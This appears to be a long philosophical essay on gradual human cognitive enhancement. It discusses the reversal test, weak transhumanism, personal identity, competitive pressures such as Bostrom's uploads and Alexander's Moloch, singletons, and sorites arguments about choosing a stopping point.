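The double test deals well with the disruption that change brings. Schools would need a new curriculum in both cases, and if avoiding that disruption doesn't justify poisoning the water, it probably doesn't justify refusing the therapy either. The test is less convincing as a way to correct for bias. A biased person might want to keep intelligence at its present level or let events take their course. The first preference would lead them to take the therapy and the second to leave the water alone, so bias alone could produce both answers that Bostrom and Ord expect. Those answers are still hard to reconcile with opposing enhancement, but they aren't independent evidence that enhancement is good.

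Neither test favours every change. Bostrom and Ord point out that if everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and there would be no obvious benefit. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that opponents of enhancement have another way to meet the burden of proof.

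The test doesn't apply to some critics of enhancement. The philosopher Michael Sandel thinks parents should be open to whatever child they get, and he seems to believe that they already have too much influence over their children. He would welcome less of it, so he isn't treating the present level as ideal. The President's Council on Bioethics is in a weaker position. In *Beyond Therapy*, it worried about much longer lives and said it wouldn't favour shorter ones either, yet it denied that the present lifespan was ideal. According to Bostrom and Ord, if the council thinks both changes would be worse, it needs to argue for that.

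### The test at other settings

The slider combines many quantities, so the test has to take them one at a time. At setting 15, the quantity might be the hours of concentration a healthy worker gets from a stimulant. Someone who objects to both an extra hour and one hour fewer needs to explain why. One possible explanation is that if employers came to expect the extra hour from everybody, workers would be more tired and no further ahead.

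At setting 60, healthy people have memory implants. Someone who rejects a larger implant but wouldn't go back to a smaller one must also explain why the present size is best. They might answer that people need to forget some things in order to forgive each other. At setting 85, added parts do most of the thinking, and many people would say they would rather have fewer. That answer passes the test immediately because it doesn't treat the present setting as the best.

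The burden of proof is therefore the same at every setting, including the best one. Suppose the value of a setting is 100 minus its distance from 60. At setting 25 the value is 65, and one step up raises it to 66, so a person who wants to stay there is wrong. At setting 60 the value is 100, and a step either way lowers it to 99, so a person who wants to stay is right, but may be no better at explaining why. The test gives people at any setting a reason to doubt that they have already found the best one, but it does not show that the next step up is good or that no best setting exists.

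The suspicion should also weaken as people enhance themselves. It is strong for today's level of intelligence because nobody set that level with human welfare in mind, so it would be a coincidence if it were ideal. A society that had spent two centuries trying small increases, and keeping only those that helped, would have moved towards a level that no small change would improve. If its members then wanted to stay there, their preference would not rest on a coincidence. There might be a better level that they could reach only by passing through worse ones, but a society that refuses every harmful step can't get there. A policy of taking only good steps would therefore itself produce a stopping point.

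Bostrom and Ord add that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, since a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. The test is clearest for the small steps that make up the slider. In a footnote they imagine a series of poisonings. Each time, people take a therapy and the poison later vanishes, until average intelligence is far above today's. They ask whether people should have refused the therapy or preserved the poison at any point. Such a point is hard to name, but it would be just as hard to name if the far end of the slider were bad.

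### Moderate steps across generations

The reversal test can support the next step, but it doesn't show how to take many steps safely. Weak transhumanists share the transhumanist goal of radical enhancement, but they plan to reach it only by repeating the moderate kind that Agar accepts. They point out that his arguments assume a population of unenhanced adults who change drastically all at once. In their view, the harm comes from the size of the change people go through rather than the level they reach. Each generation would therefore adopt a moderate improvement, live with it until it was normal, and then decide about the next.

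If each generation had 10% more memory capacity than the one before, the twenty-fifth would have almost eleven times the capacity people have now (1.1^25 ≈ 10.8). At thirty years a generation, this would take 750 years.

The plan has a gap, however. Unless parents pass their enhancements on through their genes, every child starts from the ordinary human level. A child of the twenty-fifth generation would need the whole accumulated improvement, which would be a radical change for that child. Weak transhumanists add three conditions to prevent this:

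- A new enhancement must have only moderate effects compared with the person's own baseline.
- Doctors must measure that baseline at the age of two or later.
- Where the total effect would otherwise be radical, the person must receive some of the enhancements before birth or in early childhood.

In the example, a child would receive the first twenty-four improvements before turning two. She would receive the last one as an adult, and it would add only a tenth to what she was used to.

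The age of two is less arbitrary than it looks. Children that young have only a basic sense of who they are, and they don't yet value science or sporting feats. On average, people remember nothing from before their third birthday. A child that young therefore has no settled values to lose and no memories of achievements that could later seem trivial.

This plan answers Agar's worry about an adult who loses touch with her past, but only by making nearly all of the change when she is too young to refuse it. McKibben objected to parents who make a lasting choice about their child's temperament. Under this plan, parents would make a tenfold change to their child's abilities, and so would decide what kind of earlier self she stays in touch with as an adult.

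Even a moderate change can be disturbing. Some patients receive deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve the symptoms of illnesses such as Parkinson's disease. A few of them develop new traits and wonder whether they or the device are responsible. Weak transhumanists reply that these patients wanted relief from symptoms and didn't expect their personality to change, whereas people who seek enhancement want to change and can prepare for it. Research on psychedelic drugs suggests that preparation matters, because the outcome depends partly on users' expectations and their surroundings before, during and after the experience. Enhanced people could also learn to watch themselves for changes and ask friends what they had noticed. Friends, family and social media already influence everyone's choices, so outside influence alone doesn't destroy a person's agency, but to keep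 it she needs to want the influence and be able to resist it.

Weak transhumanists admit that they don't yet have the data to confirm this. Their reply works for a woman who wants to be calmer and becomes calmer. It is less reassuring if she wanted a better memory and became short-tempered as a side effect. It doesn't work at all for infants, who have no expectations or intentions and would receive most of the enhancement under the third condition.

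Some people will refuse every step, much as the Amish refuse much of modern technology. After enough generations, their neighbours will be radically enhanced by comparison, creating the mixed society that Agar fears. Weak transhumanists largely accept this. They note that nobody held a global vote on the internet, and that their plan would at least let each generation decide whether to take the next step or end the project. A refuser who changed her mind could catch up in one leap. Because the leap might end her earlier self, she would first undergo an assessment like those some countries require before voluntary euthanasia. Apart from such cases, weak transhumanists would stop if the only step available were radical for the adults taking it.

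The comparison with the internet understates what people who refuse enhancement could lose. People who stay offline lose some convenience, but if Agar is right about moral status, unenhanced people could lose their protection against harmful medical experiments. A vote in each generation wouldn't protect them once they were a small minority.

The long pauses between steps would also give scientists time to look for signs that a further step might tip humanity into sudden, drastic change. This depends on such signs appearing before the threshold is reached. With Hoel's two connected brains, the last safe increase in bandwidth might look just like the one that merged the minds. The pauses also depend on nobody gaining much by cutting them short.

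### Taking stock along the way

In *Destiny and Desire*, the philosopher Russell Blackford (2021) also recommends going slowly, but without a detailed plan. He thinks it is reasonable to be dissatisfied with the human body, which works near its peak for only a couple of decades. He sees no duty to remain human, and suggests that people may naturally chafe at their limits. He is equally sceptical of any duty to move beyond being human. The writer Ted Chu has urged humanity to create vastly superior "cosmic beings" to carry evolution forward, but Blackford can't see why anyone would be obliged to do this unless it served something they already valued.

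Blackford is cautious because of what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experience. Such an experience teaches a person something she could learn in no other way and changes the standards by which she judges the experience. People often make transformative choices, such as having children, training as doctors or joining the army, but they can watch parents, doctors and soldiers first. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for working towards such a role, and contrasts it with the adventure of a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself".

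According to Blackford, the first radically enhanced people would be adventurers, because they would have no mentors or role models. He would therefore start with moderate enhancement and proceed through "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations". Small steps help with this, since the first people to take each one show everyone else what it is like. Blackford also thinks enhancement should at least not weaken the empathy and social bonds that people now share, which gives each stocktake something definite to check. If enhanced people were losing interest in their unenhanced relatives, that would be a reason to stop, regardless of their test scores.

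People taking stock still need values to judge by. Blackford thinks people can only choose by the values they have, but that these usually include some openness to new ones. He adds that if earlier generations had foreseen how attitudes to sex and war would change, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial.

### Approval from people who have changed

People who grew up after those changes see them as beneficial. Paul asks more generally whether a person making a transformative choice should go by her present preferences or the ones she will have afterwards. People who take stock of the changes have already been changed by them. Suppose an implant slightly improves memory and also makes its owner pleased to have it. Every owner will report being satisfied, and would do so even if the implant did nothing for memory. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the implant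 was worth having.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the human level. The tribe could not have foreseen music, poetry or humour, so Bostrom and Ord expect further enhancement to bring more such wonders. But humans judge the change by human tastes, and it would be strange if they wished their ancestors had stayed as they were. A steadier supply of food and fewer dead infants would be better evidence for enhancement, because the tribe already wanted those things.

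Being the same person might give the later judge authority over her own life, but the British philosopher Derek Parfit devised cases that cast doubt on whether she is the same person. The lecture slides *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading* present these cases as spectra. On one spectrum, a surgeon changes anything from none to all of a person's memories and character. On another, scientists replace anything from none to all of the person's cells with exact duplicates. On a combined spectrum, both changes happen together, and at the far end the scientists destroy the person and build a replica of the film star Greta Garbo.

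It is hard to believe that the original person survives as Garbo. It is also hard to believe that she stops existing at a sharp cut-off, say when surgeons have changed 43.13% of her, because she would then have reason to care enormously which of two almost identical operations she had. Parfit concludes that in many middle cases there is no answer to whether the resulting person is her.

Parfit's cases are alternative operations on one person at one time, whereas someone moves up the slider over many years. Thomas Reid, an early critic of the theory that memory makes someone the same person over time, imagined an old general who remembers his first campaign as an officer. The officer remembered being flogged at school, but the general has forgotten it. Defenders of the theory can say that the general is connected to the boy through the officer, as people are related to their ancestors through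 their parents. Moving slowly up the slider would preserve such a chain, but the operation at the Garbo end of the spectrum would break it.

Whether gradual enhancement preserves what matters depends on what a person wants to keep. Suppose she keeps 90% of what she values from each decade to the next and never recovers what she loses. After ten decades about 35% is left (0.9^10), and after twenty-two about 10%. She has lost nothing if she cares only that an unbroken chain leads from her to some future person, but she has lost most of what matters to her if she wants that person to love what she loves now. If she compares herself only with who she was a decade earlier, she will find a small change every time, so she would not notice how much she had lost in total.

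When the steps take many generations, nobody lives through all of them, but the first and last generations may still have little in common. Weak transhumanists concede that remote descendants might care about today's people roughly as much as people now care about *Homo erectus*. They regard this loss as part of humanity's progress, though the descendants would judge that progress by their own values.

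The best reply to these worries is that they also apply to growing up, since adults approve of the result by standards they acquired along the way. If approval counted for nothing once a person's standards had changed, adults would not be justified in being glad they had grown up. Bostrom and Ord even suggest that adults might benefit from continuing to grow, though they might eventually become rather different people.

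This shows that later approval can be some evidence that a change was good. But indoctrination also produces later approval, since a child who grows up in a cult usually approves of the cult. People use other evidence to tell ordinary growing up from indoctrination. Most adults can remember what they wanted as children, can explain some of what they gained in terms a child would understand, and are free to regret some of what they lost. Enhanced people could be asked for the same kind of evidence. Someone with a removable implant could even switch it off for a month and judge it again without its influence. Someone enhanced before birth could not do this, and weak transhumanists would give most enhancements at about that stage.

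## The case that competition moves the slider

Whether a society draws a line or judges each step as it comes, it assumes that its decision will determine how far enhancement goes. On a third view, competition may keep that decision from holding for long. If people who go further up the slider gain more wealth, power or descendants than people who stop, most of the world will eventually belong to those who went further. This can happen even if the people who stopped never decide that stopping was a mistake, as long as they become few or poor.

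Bostrom (2004) developed this view in detail in *The Future of Human Evolution*, two years before he and Ord proposed the reversal test. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution has led from primitive life to minds, language and science, it will probably keep leading somewhere good. The record is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. Even if the progress so far wasn't luck, it could still end.

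Bostrom argues that a bad outcome is possible, but he doesn't predict one. He argues that nobody has strong grounds for assuming or ruling out the conditions that would produce it, so we should be agnostic about progress rather than confident in it.

### Desires that no longer fit

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly anyone does this, because few people want descendants for their own sake. They want sex, and many want to bring up a child or two. Those desires produced many offspring before reliable birth control, but no longer do. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires formed in an earlier environment and have not adapted to the present one.

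If technology and society somehow stayed as they are, he expects the gap would close. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception. A culture that prized large families might also spread faster than any gene. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman.

Much of modern comfort depends on this gap. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for about two hundred years, partly because couples want fewer children than they could support and partly because children take so long to grow up. The economist Thomas Malthus expected workers to spend any extra income on raising more children until wages fell again. Bostrom thinks the conditions that have prevented this may be temporary.

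Uploading would remove the biological part of the brake. An upload, which is setting 100 on the slider, is a working copy of a person's brain that is made by scanning the original in fine detail and runs on a computer. It could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult with all the original's skills. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days. If it doubled every week, it would multiply by about 4.5 quadrillion (2^52) in a year, and no economy could keep pace. Unless someone limited copying, average income would fall until uploads could rarely afford to make another copy. Any upload that spent money on something other than work or copying would then be at a disadvantage.

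### The outsourcers and the workers

Bostrom describes two ways such a population could lose what makes life worth living. In the scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to take a mind apart into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. An upload who needs to do her accounts rents an arithmetic module and stops maintaining the skill herself. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to examine her goals and manage her life to achieve them.

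Each of these rentals saves money and resembles something people already do, such as hiring an accountant. Some uploads would prefer to think for themselves, just as some people today prefer to knit their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient and would gradually lose out to those that rent. The series is also a sorites, since no single rental seems to end the upload's mind, yet by the last one there may be nobody left who experiences anything.

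The scenario depends on minds being cleanly separable into modules. Perhaps a language module works well only with the executive module it was made for, in which case the most efficient bundle might be about the size of a human mind. Economists similarly argue that companies do some jobs themselves partly because buying services from outside has costs of its own. Bostrom accepts that human-sized minds might win for a reason like this, but he sees no ground for confidence, because the human mind may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Such brains can't copy parts of themselves at will or send large amounts of data to each other.

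He thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as a biological one, but he fears a civilisation full of complex, intelligent systems, none of which is conscious. A multinational corporation is a partial analogy. It is complex and capable, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything beyond what its staff feel, and people close one down without guilt if it does no one any good. A world with corporations but no people could be enormously rich without benefiting anyone.

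In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but have little to enjoy. People love jokes, games, dancing, friendship and sport because the underlying dispositions helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Those dispositions may not help in future. The most successful workers might do nothing but dull, intense work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

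Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive just because they impress others. Only a fit peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of fitness, and human poetry and dancing may work in a similar way. But much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without them. Uploads might also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already ask for bank statements rather than judging borrowers by their watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly wouldn't need to infer its abilities from its humor. Future beings might well show off, but in ways that nobody today would value, much as chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

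### Traits that constraints hold in place

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay on his website, Kaj Sotala makes a more general argument that also covers smaller changes than uploading. Organisms adapt to the limits of their environment, and when a limit disappears, they lose the traits it made useful. Fish that live in dark caves go blind over many generations because eyes use energy and no longer help them survive. Sotala thinks that many human traits also depend on limits. People are separate individuals partly because they can't connect their brains, and they put up with bad moods because they can't rewrite their desires. As technology removes such limits one at a time, someone will be tempted to give up each trait, and those who do may outcompete everyone else.

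Sotala's model is an experiment from 1967. In his account, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The RNA no longer had to produce a protein coat, so strands that lost the instructions for one were copied faster and took over. By his figures, the strand shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations, and the result became known as Spiegelman's monster. Popular accounts may combine results from separate experiments, so these figures may be inaccurate, but the argument depends only on the RNA getting shorter.

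A dish is a very simple environment, though. Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed, so copying speed was almost all that mattered. A person's success depends on employers, customers, friends and voters, who reward many other qualities. Spiegelman also controlled the conditions, and if he had made the RNA infect living bacteria between dishes, strands that couldn't make a coat would presumably have died out. The experiment supports the claim that useless traits tend to disappear, but it doesn't show which human traits would become useless. It suggests that this depends on who sets the conditions.

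Sotala's examples also differ in how well they support the argument from competition. He imagines someone who has a bad day and adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent, so she adjusts it again. The example shows convincingly how small steps can tempt someone, but competition would discourage this change, because a person who is perfectly content and does nothing will lose to one who goes to work. Linked brains are a better example of competitive pressure. If a group that shared its thoughts could coordinate better than separate people, individuals might have to join one or fall behind, whether or not they liked the idea.

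### Losing what everyone wants to keep

Competition can also make people give up things they still want. *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes systems that everyone inside them hates but no one can change alone. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter that costs $300 a month stops a farm's pollution, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

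When *k* of the other farms run no filter, a farmer who runs one earns 700 − *k* dollars, and a farmer who doesn't earns 999 − *k*. So a farmer gains $299 by switching off his filter, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, they all end up with nothing again. A voluntary pact doesn't solve the problem, because a farmer earns the most by being the only one who doesn't sign.

*Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's selection of quotations from the essay, gives the general principle. Once one competitor learns to gain by sacrificing something they all value, the others must sacrifice it too or be replaced by less scrupulous rivals. Everyone ends up equally competitive again, but without the thing they gave up. On the slider, the thing given up might be sleep. Suppose the lawyers in a town all enjoy sleeping eight hours, and one of them gets an implant that lets her manage on four and win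 clients from the rest. Once they all have the implant, each has as many clients as before but sleeps half as much.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish people, and suggests that even 95% selfishness would change the outcome. The fish farm offers a rough test. A farmer who switches off his filter costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total. If he values a dollar of theirs at five cents of his own, he counts that harm as about $50, much less than the $299 he gains. He would need to value their dollar at about thirty cents to keep the filter on. If the filter cost $40, five cents would be enough. A little goodwill can therefore prevent some races, where restraint takes little sacrifice and the harm to others is large.

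The fish farmers and the lawyers all dislike the result, so each would accept a rule that bound everybody. Their problem is how to enforce one. Bostrom's scenarios are harder because the winners may not dislike the result. A worker who has no taste for music loses nothing, by her own standards, in a world without it. Some futurists go further and imagine "locusts", agents that want only to expand as fast as possible. Two groups of space colonists who both want to use a galaxy can agree not to burn half of it in a race to get there. Locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement, because they want to burn resources to spread faster.

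Gradual enhancement could turn the easier problem into the harder one. The lawyers miss their sleep now and would vote for a rule to get it back. If a later upgrade removed their wish for sleep, they would have no reason to support the rule. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach while people still regret what they gave up to compete.

### Societies that hold out

Countries compete too. Allan Dafoe, who studied technology's influence on history as an academic and now works at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that technology opens. He was answering historians who doubt that technology determines how people live and say it "merely opens the door". Many groups can ignore a new tool, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

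He thinks people miss this because it is hard to see from close up. Someone standing at the water's edge sees ripples from wind and splashes from stones, but only someone who records the sea level in many places notices that it follows the Moon. Similarly, a historian who studies a single decision sees people with ideas and interests, because wars are rare and the fear of them is mostly in the background.

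Japan is Dafoe's main example. Its Tokugawa rulers, who held power for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to open the country to trade, and showed what his cannon could do to the shore. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island. A country on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner.

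Dafoe admits that few cases are this clear, and that military competition has declined greatly in modern times. He also gives a case that involves no invasion, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept small local power stations, which arguably suited its tradition of local democracy, until their extra cost became too great and the country moved towards a national grid.

Both cases support the claim that a way of life people chose can become too hard to keep, but they are weaker evidence that competition will move the slider. Japan adopted steamships and cannon, which didn't alter the bodies or minds of the people who used them. A country whose rivals have pilots with brain implants may give its own pilots implants, but it may also switch to better aircraft or to aircraft without pilots. Competition moves people up the slider only if changing the person works better than changing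 the tool.

### How quickly it would happen

The speed of displacement depends heavily on the setting. Suppose an enhanced group makes up 1% of the population and has 10% more surviving children in each generation than everyone else. The group would become half of the population in about 48 generations, or 1,450 years. If the 1% were uploads who doubled every week while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, they would reach half in less than seven weeks.

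Ordinary reproduction might favour people who refuse enhancement. According to figures Bostrom cites, university-educated women have 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of education. If people who wanted brain implants were like people who want degrees, those who refused implants would have more children, especially in groups like the Hutterites. So until people can copy themselves, the pressure to move up has to come mainly through jobs, markets and armies. These can change how people live within a few years, but people who refuse usually survive and can still vote.

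Bostrom adds that people may act before competition forces them to. If a country expects to eventually lose its position because of its festivals and long holidays, it may cut them back now. This could bring the effects of competition forward by generations, even if the forecast was wrong.

### What might survive

Critics of these arguments often point to history. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a post by a newcomer to LessWrong, argues that life is pretty good and the worst Malthusian outcomes haven't come about. This is fair evidence against the view that competition destroys everything quickly, but it is weaker evidence against Bostrom, who agrees that the last two centuries were good and attributes this to a gap between human desires and human circumstances that technology may close.

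A more promising reply is that human traits may be only a small disadvantage in competition, or may even be useful. Nobody knows what consciousness is for. It may come automatically with any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thinking. If so, a civilisation of such minds would still contain conscious beings, however fiercely they competed. Rest and friendship could survive because exhausted or lonely workers make mistakes. But competition would protect these traits only as far as they helped people compete. An employer who cares only about output gives people just enough holiday to keep them productive, and would allow a worker an hour of music a day only if she needed it to do her job well.

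The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also expects competition to preserve some good things. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that evolution needs only inherited traits that affect how many descendants there are. Most advanced futures would meet those conditions, however rich they were. Even if future beings could use 99.99% of the energy in a region that expanded at nearly the speed of light, the supply would be finite, and growing lineages would eventually reach its limits. Beings with no interest in reproducing would still have to compete with these lineages for space.

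But Schwitzgebel thinks the competition need not be hostile or bleak, because evolution often rewards cooperation and sexual selection might favour great artistic taste or kindness. He even sees an advantage in rivalry, because people who could have anything they wanted might find nothing worth striving for. Bostrom's point about uploads applies to sexual selection, which can't favour taste in beings that reproduce by copying themselves. Cooperation is more secure, because it is useful in almost any environment. But it is mostly useful between parties that can help or harm each other, so it offers less to people who have fallen far behind.

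Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A group may lose what it has and go extinct, or it may keep everything it has and still make up an ever smaller share of the whole. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends a little on music and friendship, and its wealth grows by 1% a year. The other spends nothing on them, and its wealth grows by 1.1%. After 1,000 years the first group has only about 37% as much wealth as the second, but about 21,000 times as much as it started with.

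Bostrom would call even a peaceful decline of this kind a disaster, because the faster group would use up resources that the slower group could have used for something worthwhile. Someone who mainly wants humanity to go on living well might find 37% acceptable. But growth can't continue forever. When it stops, one group can gain only at another's expense, and the slower group will need a way to keep what it owns.

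### Law and trade

People might not have to compete in person. A parent who isn't strong can still keep a child safe by hiring a guard and telling the guard what to do. Similarly, people at setting 20 could own businesses in which people at setting 90, or machines, did all the work, and spend the profits on lives that no efficient worker would lead.

Bostrom has several doubts about leaving this to the market. The more powerful group might take the property, either in a coup or by persuading governments to pass laws in its favour. The owners' values might also change. If a few of their children in each generation decided to become full-time competitors, and fewer switched back, the owners would slowly disappear even if no one took their property. Finally, the survival of a human way of life is a public good. A million people may all want it to exist in the distant future, but each knows that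 their contribution makes almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

He suggests a safeguard for changing one's values that would also help at lower settings of the slider. Before someone modifies herself, she could give people she trusts the power to reverse the change if they believe that, before the change, she would not have approved of the result. An upload could give this job to an unmodified copy of herself. This arrangement would catch an implant that makes its owner pleased to have it, at least the first time. But if her friends had been getting implants at the same rate, they might no longer notice anything to reverse.

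Property is easier to protect when defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Japan didn't have to match the strength of the Western powers while the sea provided most of its defence, but the steamship ended that protection. It is hard to predict whether a small group could defend itself against a far more enhanced one, and each new weapon could change the answer.

### A power without rivals

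Bostrom therefore asks how people could control their own evolution. One idea is to prevent mindless or joyless competitors from arising. Careful copying could eliminate random mutations, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules would still produce new kinds of people. Preventing that would require a society in which nothing changed. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and there is no decent way to make them disappear.

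He prefers to change the economic incentives. Governments could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their functions together, so that outsourcing continued where it was most useful and whole minds could still earn a living. Governments wouldn't need to eliminate mindless workers. A society can benefit from them, much as people benefit from other species, as long as they don't take over the places where people live.

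A single country would have trouble sustaining such a policy. If it taxed its most efficient workers, rival countries that didn't would grow faster. The country would then have to drop the tax to keep up, or its rivals would eventually displace it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could survive without being as productive as possible.

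Besides a world government, Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a permanent alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself. Some versions would hardly interfere with daily life. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion, hoping for what he calls a Gardener, which would protect human values from competition. He thinks a strict government in one country wouldn't be enough, because unconstrained foreign rivals would probably outcompete it.

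Sotala doubts that a singleton would work and expects humanity to vanish eventually, though he gives little argument for this. Schwitzgebel offers a reason to share the doubt about a singleton. He suspects that any future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because one exponentially growing lineage is enough to restart the competition. To prevent this, a singleton would have to find every such lineage early, wherever it arose, for as long as the singleton lasted.

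Coordination short of a singleton may be enough for much of the slider. The argument against national policies assumes that a small disadvantage has time to accumulate, as it would among uploads that copy themselves every week. A country that forbids memory implants for healthy people may lose some business each year, but it can observe the loss and reconsider. It can also agree on common rules with its main trading partners, so that none of them gains much by going further. Such rules would only have to last until people understood the next step better, not for millions of years, and they could fail in one place without failing everywhere.

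The strongest reason to try weaker arrangements first is that a singleton is itself dangerous. Bostrom warns that creating one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he treats what anyone should promote now as a separate question. A singleton would also find it hard to learn from its mistakes. Japan's rulers discovered what they had given up when foreign ships appeared off the coast. If a world authority stopped everyone at a badly chosen setting, or pushed everyone past a good one, there would be no outside society to reveal the mistake.

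## Whether it can be rational to stop at an arbitrary setting

Even a world authority with no rivals would have to choose a setting, and so would a person choosing only for herself. Suppose she stops at 50. Setting 51 is almost exactly the same, so she seems to have no reason to refuse it except that she has to stop somewhere. If that isn't a good enough reason at 50, it won't be good enough at 51 or 52 either.

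Anyone who defends her has to explain what is wrong with the tolerance premise, the claim that if one setting is acceptable, the next one is too. They also have to explain why she should keep to a limit she could move by one setting without noticing any difference.

### Where the tolerance premise fails

"Acceptable" is a vague word, like "heap". It clearly applies to some settings and clearly doesn't apply to others, and well-informed people hesitate over the borderline settings in between. Philosophers have three main theories about borderline cases.

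Some think there is a sharp boundary, even though no one knows where it is and perhaps no one could. If setting 62 is the last acceptable one, for example, the tolerance premise is false because it fails at the step from 62 to 63. It is hard to believe that the way people use a word could fix such an exact limit. Defenders accept this oddity because it lets them keep ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false.

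Others think there are many admissible limits, because people have never used "acceptable" precisely enough to settle on one. Someone could draw the limit at 45, 62 or 70 without misusing the word. On the best-known version of this view, supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true wherever we draw the limit within the admissible range. So "setting 10 is acceptable" is true, while "setting 60 is acceptable" is neither true nor false. "Some setting is the last acceptable one" is also true, because there is a last one wherever we draw the limit, but it isn't true of any particular setting that it is the last. The tolerance premise is false because it fails at some setting on every way of drawing the limit.

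On the third theory, truth comes in degrees. Suppose that "setting *k* is acceptable" is completely true at setting 0 and becomes 0.01 less true with each step. On a common version of the theory, "if setting 50 is acceptable, then setting 51 is" is 0.99 true, because its second half is only slightly less true than its first. Relying on one such statement introduces little error, but the argument for setting 100 relies on a hundred of them. Their shortfalls add up to 1, so nearly true premises lead to a completely false conclusion. This theory explains especially well why each step seems fine.

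Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), notes that the first two theories both imply that some step breaks the tolerance premise. They differ only on whether the step is unknowable or there is no fact about which one it is. Supporters of degrees of truth would say that the premise is nearly true, but not true enough to use a hundred times. The philosopher Elia Zardini makes a more radical proposal, which is to keep the premise and change the logic so that each inference from one setting to the next is valid, but a chain of them may not be. None of these theories allows an argument from setting 0 to setting 100.

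Sorites arguments don't help opponents of the first step either. Asgeirsson explains in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that people have used the sorites to argue against abortion at any stage: if abortion is permissible at one time, it is permissible a moment later, and so on until just before birth. But either the argument has a false premise, or it is invalid, or we should accept its conclusion after all. Rejecting only the first step doesn't help, because the reverse chain then rules out everything, as with the slider. Asgeirsson thinks only a causal version of such an argument could be respectable.

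However, the theories give the woman at setting 50 very little guidance. She can't discover the last acceptable setting if it is hidden, and on the other two theories no particular setting is the last acceptable one.

### A peak with no visible edge

She presumably cares less about the word "acceptable" than about how good each setting would be for her. Suppose the value of setting *k* is:

V(*k*) = *k* − *k*²/100

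The first term stands for the benefits of enhancement, which grow by 1 with every step. The second stands for the drawbacks, which start tiny and grow faster with every step.

| Setting | Value | Effect of taking the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.99 |
| 25 | 18.75 | +0.49 |
| 40 | 24 | +0.19 |
| 49 | 24.99 | +0.01 |
| 50 | 25 | −0.01 |
| 60 | 24 | −0.21 |
| 75 | 18.75 | −0.51 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
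| 100 | 0 | none left |

The best setting is 50. Going on to 51 loses her only 0.01 units, which is too little to notice, but the fifty steps from 50 to 100 lose her all 25 units she had gained. She couldn't tell from setting 50 itself that she had reached the top. The steps on either side look the same, and she would have to be implausibly sensitive to tell a gain of 0.01 from a loss of 0.01.

She might hope to stop when she feels things getting worse. Suppose she notices any loss of 0.1 or more. She would feel the step from 55 to 56, a loss of 0.11, and if she stopped there she would be only 0.36 below the peak. But this depends on the size of the steps. If engineers made each step a tenth as large, no step would bring a loss as large as 0.1, and she could go all the way to 100 and lose everything without feeling a loss. To protect herself, she would have to compare her setting with one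 much further away, for example by asking people at 80 how they live.

The example also shows why an arbitrary stop can be sensible. Every setting from 40 to 60 has a value of at least 24. If she picked one of them at random, she would lose at most 1 unit out of 25, whereas if she refused to stop until she found a setting that stood out, she would lose all 25. She has a strong reason to stop somewhere in the middle, even though she has almost no reason to prefer one middle setting to another. Philosophers tell a similar story about Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either, when it should just pick one.

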